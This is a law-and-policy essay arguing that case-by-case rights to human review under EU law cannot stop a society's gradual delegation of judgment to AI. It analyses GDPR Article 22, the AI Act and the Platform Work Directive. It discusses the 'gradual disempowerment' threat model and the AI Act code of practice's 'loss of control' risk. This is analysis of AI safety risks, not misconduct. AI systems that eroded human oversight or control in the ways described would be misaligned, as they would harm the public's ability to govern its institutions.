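# Why case-by-case rights to human review fail against cumulative delegation to AI

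## Rights to human review and the delegation of judgment at scale

A right to human review legally entitles people to have a human reconsider a decision that a machine made about them. France enacted an early version in 1978, and the idea has spread as banks, employers and public offices have begun using software to grant loans, screen job applications and assess benefit claims. *The right to human decision*, a study of the proposal's law and ethics, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some form of it.

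The right to human review protects one person against one decision. Cumulative delegation is a separate worry, in which a whole society transfers judgment to AI through many steps, none of them objectionable alone. If this went far enough, hardly any important decision would rest on a human's own assessment of the case, although nobody had chosen that outcome. Whether a case-by-case right could prevent this depends first on what the right lets people do.

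### Three forms of the right

In its most familiar form, the right to human review lets a person contest a machine's decision before a human. For example, if a bank's software rejects a home loan application, the applicant can object, and a loan officer with authority to reverse the decision reads the file. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows why people want this right. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into the result.

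A second proposal lets people opt out of automated decisions and have a human decide from the start. A patient at a clinic that uses software to rank arrivals could ask for a nurse to assess her instead. Huq mentions a nurses' union that ran a campaign urging patients to demand human medical judgment. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation appears on its face to provide this kind of opt-out, with exceptions.

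Lawmakers can also exclude machines from a class of decisions altogether, creating a reserved domain in which humans decide even if no affected person asks them to. A familiar example is a rule that only a judge may send someone to prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a partial step in this direction in 2016, when it held that an algorithmic risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

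In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Shany finds that the content of the right to human review is still in flux, with some laws framing it as a ban on automated decisions, some as an opt-out and some as an appeal. The choice matters a great deal for cumulative delegation. A ban reserves a domain of decisions for humans and so fixes in advance the number of cases they judge, while under an opt-out or an appeal that number depends on how many affected people ask.

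Even a person who asks for human review may get less than she expects. *The right to human decision* points out that the line between a human and an AI decision is already unclear, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which examines submissions on how people should contest algorithmic decisions, notes that procedures for reviewing human decisions always have a human reviewer. But if AI can make a decision, it may also be able to review one.

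Most of the reasons lawmakers give for a right to human review, as Shany collects them, concern the person subject to the decision: arbitrary treatment, discrimination, exclusion from the process, and the indignity of a decision made without empathy. He also lists democratic legitimacy, which extends furthest beyond the individual case.

### A country that delegates one office at a time

Imagine a country with competent officials and decent laws. Its benefits office has a six-month backlog and adopts a model that clears claims in a day, with fewer mistakes than the overworked caseworkers made. Its lenders adopt AI for the reasons the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* sets out for British firms, including better fraud detection and faster service. Its hospitals are short of doctors and use software to choose which scans a doctor sees first. Employers with thousands of applicants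 for a post use a model to draw up the shortlist. Its judges start by using AI for routine tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges in the United States are trying out generative AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. The judges in the imagined country later ask it to draft rulings as well.

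These are good reasons, and refusing to act on them does harm. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and, under community pressure, went back to human choices that found far fewer. *Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024) concludes more generally that the law should recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people. A country that followed this advice in every office would be acting sensibly each time.

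Twenty years later, a claimant whom the model wrongly refused can complain and have a human review her case. Claimants it rightly refused have no complaint, nor do borrowers who got their loans or patients whose scans reached a doctor in time. But caseworkers used to read thousands of ordinary files and notice where the eligibility rules misfired, for example when a seasonal worker's August earnings looked like a salary. They told their managers, and occasionally a rule changed. Nobody reads ordinary files any more. The office does not replace caseworkers who retire, so the reviewer pool, the people able to judge such a case competently without the machine's answer, shrinks each year. The human-judged share, the fraction of decisions in a field that a human judges at first instance or on review, has fallen close to nothing in all five fields. If parliament came to dislike how the country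 treats its poor, few people would be left who could explain what was going wrong or do the work differently.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) isolates this kind of loss by assuming that AI carries out every task flawlessly once people have set the goals. It argues that delegation then stays accountable only if enough human capacity persists across affected people, intermediaries and professional communities. No society can require everyone to master every operation they depend on, so this standard applies to institutions as much as to individuals. The standard seems right, and it makes the loss a matter of degree, because a country can delegate a great deal and still meet it.

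The people of the imagined country wrote the rules the machines apply, so one could object that they still decide. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) takes up this objection. It holds that some decisions, including those that depend on moral judgment nobody can fully specify in advance, require an agent whom others can hold to account for consequences no one foresaw. For an income threshold, which a legislature can write down, the objection looks sound at first. It weakens over time because the people who write a rule need to learn how it affects particular lives, and in the imagined country the people who knew that are gone.

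A society's loss of human judgment is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems, bad decisions and biased systems. A bad decision is an error in a single case, like the flag on Catherine Taylor's record, and a reviewer can correct it. A biased system errs in a pattern, for instance by scoring one ethnic group's applicants too low. Each file may look unremarkable, so detecting the bias takes statistics, and correcting it requires changing the system. But a society can stop exercising judgment even when its systems are accurate and fair, and every gain in accuracy removes one more reason to keep people doing the work.

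Huq considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision, including system-level effects on social power, and finds that none supports the right in general. He prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", with due process, privacy and equality built into it. This right may well protect people from bad decisions and biased systems better than a human reviewer would. But it would not keep people in the practice of judging, except in the morally charged decisions from which Huq would bar machines anyway.

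### The gradual disempowerment argument

The imagined country loses the capacity to influence its own institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the process could end with humanity losing this influence for good, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, which constrains them even when nobody is steering. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and extend political rights. Its police can refuse an order, and its officials use discretion in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate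 steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent. The closest test is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or other external sources. Such a state taxes its citizens less and can be less accountable to them.

AI reduces how much firms and governments need people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others, but AI that could compete with human thinking in general would leave them little to move to. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge on principle lose ground to rivals that do not. As the need for people shrinks, so does their ability to steer these institutions deliberately. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who can run the plant without the strikers, and elected politicians may come to rely on AI systems to tell them what to legislate and even what the law is.

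Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not be able to hold failing ones in check, because influence between institutions runs in any direction. A company made rich by automation, for example, can spend its wealth on changing policy. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If the state taxes AI profits to support citizens who no longer earn, it protects their incomes but also gains economic leverage over people whose taxes it used to depend on. The process ends with people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even though each AI system may have done exactly what its owner asked.

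The argument bears on review because human judgment in offices and courts is one of the ties it describes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that meaningful review of an AI-run bureaucracy might itself depend on further AI. They think rules that mandate human oversight are likely to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around such a rule grows with the value it sacrifices. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a narrower mechanism inside the institution. Managers treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, and each bypass leaves the institution less able to exercise judgment. Eventually people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest anything.

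The argument depends heavily on the claim that need, more than law or conviction, keeps institutions serving people. The rentier comparison only partly supports this, because a state that developed on oil revenue may never have built strong courts and parties, while a democracy that stopped needing its citizens' labour would start out with both. The final step, to permanent disempowerment, is also hard to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which describes the same pathway of individually reasonable delegations, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. Cumulative delegation could therefore be well advanced, and regrettable, in a country that could still reverse it.

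### Would people let it happen?

The most developed criticism of the argument is sociological. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, charges Kulveit and colleagues with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He objects that in their account feedback loops only reinforce the danger and citizens look on while it grows. History suggests that people do resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have more recently struck for rules on AI. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail, and people who believe AI is about to displace them may force a change of course before it can. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity". He adds that the European Union,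 China and the United States govern AI so differently that a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of the forecast, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of the mechanism. Jedlička himself grants that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that a suppressed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades, and that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. Kulveit and colleagues say that intervention is still possible, but that resistance might fail because a country that forgoes the economic gains of AI may end up weaker than countries whose populations have given up more.

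The loom-breakers' and the writers' grievance was about their livelihoods. A government can settle that kind of grievance with income support or protected jobs and still leave machines deciding benefit claims. When delegation accumulates quietly, as when an office does not replace its retiring caseworkers, people have little to protest about. Jedlička's brakes are therefore most likely to work where AI takes people's jobs, and may not work where it takes over judgment that no one was fighting to keep. He does establish that the slide is not automatic and that law is among the things that might slow it.

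### How much judgment has already moved

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) find "insufficient evidence" to say how common AI delegation is, because most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe what people do when a decision matters. They reserve the term for cases in which a person adopts an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Asking a chatbot for background does not qualify, though acting on its answer may. They also warn against assuming that delegation is harmful, because AI advice can reach people who could never afford a professional.

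Their definition concerns individuals who consult language models, but it also applies to institutions, where the available figures have the same defect. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports from the same survey that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, that about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, and that 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The figures are two years old, and the regulators are working on an update. They also count uses rather than decisions. One autonomous system might decide a million applications while a dozen advisory tools are used on a few hundred, so the figures don't show whether humans judge a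 large or small share of British lending applications.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) surveyed American federal judges in late 2025. The researchers drew a random sample of 502 judges and believe theirs is the first study of federal judges' AI use to do so, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 5.4% (six judges) used one daily, and 38.4% never did, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). These percentages are rough because fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges responded. Using AI also does not necessarily mean delegating the ruling, since a judge might use it only to draft a procedural history.

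Better counts of how often officials accept a model's answer would still not distinguish sensible reliance from abdication. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, holds that deference is not disempowering in itself but becomes so when it leads, for example, to a distorted picture of reality or to value judgments that are not authentically the person's own. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. The corresponding measure for benefits, credit, medicine, hiring and justice would be the share of decisions that humans judge, which the surveys of lenders and judges do not provide. The surveys show that institutions are adopting AI widely, which is a precondition of cumulative delegation, but they do not show that such delegation has happened.

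## What EU law gives the person and what it demands of the system

European Union law regulates automated decisions through both individual rights and system-level duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights regarding decisions that machines make about them. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, both adopted in 2024, add duties for the makers or users of an AI system to provide human supervision whether or not anyone complains. Defenders of the individual right can therefore admit that it leaves gaps but argue that these duties fill them.

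### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The French data protection law of January 1978 barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. It was less strict with public offices and private firms, which could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis of their decision. The word "sole" has shaped every later European version of the rule.

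Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. Scholars have called Article 15 a dead letter, and a 2014 German judgment suggests one reason. A woman sued SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, to find out how it had calculated her score. The Federal Court of Justice held that scoring amounts to an automated decision only if the lender acts on the score without any human examining the substance. SCHUFA could therefore attribute decisions to lenders, who could in turn attribute them to their employees.

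### Article 22 element by element

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gives a person the right not to have a machine alone decide about her, whether or not it does so by profiling her, if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The right applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. It is less clear whether software that sorts or advises makes decisions. A hospital system that sets the order in which a doctor sees scans may not make a "decision" about any patient, although it determines how long each one waits.

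The decision must also be solely automated, meaning that no human has real influence on the outcome. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned companies against inventing human involvement to escape the rule. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a 2023 case against Uber. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as solely automated.

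Courts can therefore examine whether human reviewers merely approved the machine's output, but they need evidence of how the staff worked, and the company holds most of it. But if a competent official reads each file carefully and agrees with the machine 99 times in 100, her decisions probably fall outside Article 22, even if she has come to rely on the machine for the answer over the years.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that seriously affect the person. The guidelines count the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a social benefit and refusal of entry to a country as legal effects. Decisions that affect someone's finances, health care, job or education can be similarly significant. This threshold is reasonable for a right that people must exercise one at a time, since few people would want a hearing about a film recommendation. But a society also exercises judgment in small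 matters, and Article 22 does not cover the delegation of millions of these minor decisions to AI.

The rule has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is hard to rely on when the parties are very unequal, as with an employer or a public office, but a borrower who wants an answer within a minute may gladly consent.

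The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. The guidelines require a company to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, but they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may be unable to make a first selection without full automation. Necessity therefore depends partly on how much work the available staff can handle, so the exception can widen as a company employs fewer reviewers. An employer that has already laid off most of its recruiters can more easily show that it needs the software, and Article 22 did not require it to keep them.

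When a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, the legislature chooses the safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The familiar right to human review is one of these safeguards, and the person has to ask for it.

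### Two judgments on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its first major ruling on Article 22 in December 2023, in a case that again involved SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase errors. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.

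SCHUFA argued, as German law had long allowed, that it only produced information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held instead that producing the score is an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The Court also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank that took the formal decision could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it said it had made no decision.

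This shifts attention from whether a human was present to how much weight the machine's output carried, which makes it harder for companies to hide behind a final human signature. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly", and the case concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is unclear whether the same reasoning covers a caseworker who nearly always follows her own office's software.

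The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if no affected person invokes it. This is the best legal answer to the objection that Article 22 works only case by case. If it is a prohibition, a data protection authority can enforce it against a lender that nobody has complained about, and the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 22 is then closer to a ban than to an opt-out, in the terms used earlier.

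The ban in Article 22 has wide exceptions. Once a lender can rely on one of them, it may automate every decision of that kind, and the number that humans judge then depends on how many borrowers ask for human review. An authority that investigates the lender checks whether its decisions fit an exception and has no reason to check how many other lenders have automated theirs. If every bank in a country obtained valid consent for every automated loan decision, all of them could comply with Article 22 while the share of loan decisions made by humans fell close to zero.

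The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerned what a person can find out. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. CK then had to go to court in Vienna to enforce the order, and the court noticed that the agency's disclosures indicated good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

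The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough, but giving her a complex mathematical formula would not. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a general rule against disclosing trade secrets.

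The Court linked this explanation to the right to contest, which makes sense because a borrower who does not know why she was refused has little basis for contesting the decision. The explanation still helps only in the individual case. CK can learn which facts about her counted, but the explanation does not have to cover whether anyone at the operator or the agency could still assess a customer without the score.

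### Duties that apply without a complaint

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, selecting job applicants and helping judges interpret facts and apply the law. The list covers all but one of the fields in the imagined country, and some medical software falls under the Act separately, as part of a regulated product.

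Article 14 mainly addresses the companies that build these systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The stated aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

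Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before the user acts on it, though legislators may waive this for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 doesn't require people to check every decision in other high-risk uses, so a single trained person could lawfully oversee software that decides 50,000 applications a month.

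Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when they use a listed system to make or help make decisions about them. The competence requirement is the closest the Act comes to protecting the reviewer pool, because a bank that had dismissed everyone who understood lending might struggle to meet it. But someone can be competent to supervise scoring software without being able to assess a borrower unaided. The Act also sets no minimum number of overseers and does not require them to keep judging cases themselves.

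Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, to private providers of public services, and to organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom this will affect, what harm it might do them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. It then notifies the supervising authority of the results. The authority could add up these notifications to learn how many benefits offices had adopted such systems and how heavily they used them, but no provision requires this. Each assessment concerns one deployer's use of one system and looks for harm to the people affected. If the system is accurate and fair, each office that adopts it can complete its assessment honestly, however many others have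 already done so.

Some systems never reach this stage. Under Article 6, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. Few people want a rights assessment for software that puts documents in order, but delegation often begins with such tasks. A European court that used AI only to draft procedural histories might reasonably claim the exemption. If its judges later used the same software to draft rulings, that use could become high-risk, but by then they would have grown used to learning about a case from the software's summary.

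Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person the right to an explanation of a significant decision that a deployer based on a listed high-risk system's output, if she considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so a human's sign-off does not defeat the claim, as it can under Article 22 of the GDPR. But Article 86 does not give her a right to human review, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such an explanation.

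### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It protects human judgment more strongly than the AI Act does, but only in this sector.

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how individual decisions that their systems make or support affect the people who work for them. Platforms must employ enough people to do this, and those people need the competence and authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Without that protection, they would risk their jobs each time they contradicted the software and would have little reason to form their own views. Article 10 also reserves a few decisions for humans, namely those that restrict, suspend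 or terminate a worker's account or do equivalent harm.

Article 11 gives individual workers the right to obtain an explanation of an automated or machine-supported decision from a human contact, and to ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it.

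This last duty connects the two layers, because one driver's complaint can lead to a correction that protects every driver on the platform. It also answers one objection to individual rights, that they correct a single decision and leave its cause in place. But the correction still concerns decisions that went wrong, so a platform could leave job allocation to software indefinitely if the software did it lawfully and fairly.

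### One refused loan under both layers

Suppose Marta applies online for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank's model scores her below the cut-off, and the software refuses her within a minute. The model has treated a year of parental leave as unemployment.

Article 22 covers this refusal because it is a decision that no human influenced, and the GDPR's preamble gives this situation as an example. Assuming that the bank can rely on contract or consent, Marta may ask for a human to intervene. A loan officer then reads her file, sees the mistake and approves the loan. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets her demand human review whenever an assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, so the bank cannot defeat her request by showing that an employee had some part in the refusal.

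Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the bank will also have to assess the scoring system before first using it, appoint a competent overseer and monitor the results. The overseer might notice that the model rejects many applicants with an employment gap of about a year, and ask the developer to correct it. The correction would help Marta even if she never complained, as well as applicants who had no idea why the bank turned them down. The system-level duties are clearly better suited to errors of this kind.

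Suppose the bank corrects the model and, over the next five years, does not replace the loan officers who leave. It keeps four to handle complaints and supervise the software, and its competitors do much the same. Borrowers can still obtain a human review, the overseers are still trained, and each bank has filed its assessment. None of this breaches either layer of the law, although almost all the judgment that the country's loan officers used to exercise has gone.

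| | Claims of the affected person | Duties on makers and users |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | GDPR Articles 15 and 22; AI Act Article 86; Platform Work Directive Article 11 | AI Act Articles 14, 26 and 27; Platform Work Directive Article 10 |
| Who triggers it | The person, by asking; an authority can also enforce the Article 22 prohibition unasked | The maker or user, by building or deploying the system |
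| Unit examined | One decision about one person | One system, usually as one organisation uses it |
| What is measured | Whether the decision was lawful and correct, and whether the explanation was adequate | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; on platforms, effects on workers |
| Remedy | Explanation, human review, reversal, sometimes compensation | Override, redesign or withdrawal of the system; fines for some breaches |

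### Whether any law counts what humans still judge

The table suggests that neither layer measures how much human judgment remains in a sector. This claim needs testing against the EU laws that cover more than single decisions and single users.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, every year. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections. The companies must reduce the risks they find and submit to independent audits. If people stopped forming their own political opinions because a search engine's AI answered every question, an assessor could fairly describe that as an effect on civic discourse. But each company has to assess only the effects of its own service, and the duty does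 not extend to lenders, benefits offices or courts.

The same Act's reporting rules come much closer. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user reasons and disclose any use of automation. All but the smallest platforms also send these statements to a public European Commission database, which records whether each decision was fully, partly or not automated. The largest platforms must also report how many people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language. Researchers can therefore estimate the share of content moderation decisions that humans make and follow it over time.

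The estimate would be imperfect because platforms report on themselves, and "partly automated" may cover both careful review and a click made without thought. The Act also sets no minimum for human decisions. But it shows that a legislature can require this kind of count, and could ask lenders or benefits offices to record the same fact about each refusal.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models may miss the risk from cumulative delegation. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The definition covers negative effects on "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, which could be read to include a general loss of human judgment. But the code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, singles out four risks: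 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In cumulative delegation, humans may keep that control over every model. The duty also applies to each developer for its own model, whereas a society can delegate its judgment to dozens of models, none of which contributes enough to look like a systemic risk.

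German tax law offers a better precedent. Tax offices may issue assessments entirely by machine, which a statute authorises under the second exception in Article 22. The tax code requires their risk-management software to select a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine in full, and officials may also pick out further cases themselves. The code does not put a figure on "sufficient", and its purpose is to collect taxes correctly, but random selection also gives officials ordinary returns that no taxpayer has disputed and no software has flagged. In the imagined country's benefits office, nobody reads files like these any more.

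The claim therefore holds for the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, none of which requires anyone to measure how much human judgment a sector retains. It would be wrong about what law can do, because European law already provides for counting human decisions in one field, and German law guarantees some in another.

### The law in December 2026

Most of the system-level duties do not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law in the Digital Omnibus package. Parliament approved the change on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that the vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those that score borrowers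 or rank job applicants, now begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI used as a safety component in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that the necessary technical standards and support measures must be in place first.

The delay matters more for cumulative delegation than for single errors. A borrower whom a bank wrongly refuses in 2027 can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and the consumer credit rules. But in the meantime institutions will adopt many systems without the assessment that Article 27 of the AI Act requires. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply. Since Article 86 of the Act depends on the high-risk classification, its practical value before December 2027 is doubtful.

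The individual's rights are under revision too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus law on data protection that would rewrite Article 22. The new text would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions to that right would become permitted grounds for making such decisions. The contract ground would apply even if a human could have taken the decision.

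Replacing the right with a list of permissions may change less than it appears to, because the Court already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, and solely automated decisions outside the list would remain unlawful. The change to the contract ground is more serious. Currently, a bank has a harder time showing that full automation is necessary if its loan officers could easily handle the applications. Under the Commission's text, having those officers would make no difference. The proposal would thus remove one of the few places in EU law where having people who can do the work counts as a reason to keep using them.

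The EU's data protection authorities objected to the rewrite in a joint opinion, which the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dates to 11 February 2026. The proposal also came without an impact assessment, so the Commission offered no formal estimate of how many decisions would pass from people to machines under the rewritten Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the rotating presidency, records that many member states raised the lack of an assessment as a concern, chiefly about other parts of the package.

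Member governments, which negotiate through the Council, soon retreated from the rewrite, though apparently only in part. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The preamble to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise dated 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it appears to keep the Commission's statement that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could also take it. A preamble is not binding in the way an article is, but courts use it to interpret the articles, and a bank relying on the contract exception would certainly quote that statement.

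The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 22 was not in the presidency's June list of GDPR amendments, nor is it in the summary of the October position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, so the article has probably survived in the Council's version. Whether the contract exception is still as strong depends on whether the October text kept the sentence from May.

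Parliament had not settled its own position when the Council agreed. Rudl reports that it was due to do so in February, after which the two institutions can begin negotiating a final text. The Council records that national leaders wanted all such packages agreed by the end of 2026, a deadline this schedule already misses. Until the negotiators finish, Article 22 remains law as the EU adopted it in 2016, and a company that relies on the contract exception still has to show that full automation is necessary.

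## The argument that single-case rights miss a cumulative loss

The claim that a right to human review cannot stop cumulative delegation rests on five premises:

1. The right leads a human to judge a delegated decision only if an affected person invokes it.
2. Affected people invoke it for only a small fraction of the decisions that institutions delegate.
3. When someone does invoke it, the reviewer examines that one decision and can at most restore human judgment there.
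4. The right does not otherwise limit how many decisions institutions delegate.
5. If the human-judged share falls far enough, a society loses something of value, even if its machines decide well.

If all five are true, a society could grant every request for human review and still suffer the loss. It doesn't follow that the loss will happen, or that the right is useless to the people who invoke it.

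The first premise is true of appeals and opt-outs but not of bans, so it holds for Article 22 of the GDPR only where an exception lets a company automate the decision. The second and third premises depend on four gaps in what a review right covers.

People do not contest decisions that favour them, and a claimant whom the model overpays has a reason not to point out the error.

Many important decisions also concern no particular person. A health ministry might use a model to divide its budget between regions, a research funder to choose which diseases to study, and a parliament's staff to draft the rules on who qualifies for a benefit. Someone refused the benefit can contest how the office applied the rules to her, and in some countries whether they are lawful, but she cannot have a human reconsider whether they are good rules. This gap is larger than the number of such decisions suggests,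 because one drafted rule can govern millions of cases.

A reviewer handling a complaint sees one file, with no baseline for judging change across all claims. The file does not show that caseworkers decided four-fifths of such claims ten years ago and decide a tenth of them now. Even a reviewer who knew this could not reverse a correct decision because of it.

Finally, the remedy restores human judgment in only one case. If the reviewer finds that the model was wrong, the claimant gets a human decision, but the next claim still goes to the model, perhaps after a correction.

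### Ten million decisions

Suppose, for illustration, that a country's benefits offices make 10 million decisions a year and delegate 90% of them to AI. Claimants contest 1% of the delegated decisions, and a human reviews each of those. Humans then decide 1 million cases initially and 90,000 on review, so they judge 10.9% of all cases. If *d* is the fraction of decisions delegated and *t* is the take-up, meaning the fraction of delegated decisions that claimants contest, the share judged by humans is (1 − *d*) + *d* × *t*.

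A campaign that raised take-up tenfold, to 10%, would raise the human-judged share only to 19%. To bring that share back to half, claimants would have to contest 44% of all delegated decisions, which they could not do if most decisions went their way. If the model approves 70% of claims, it refuses 2.7 million people, so even the tenfold increase would require one in three of them to object. If all of them objected, the share would reach 37%.

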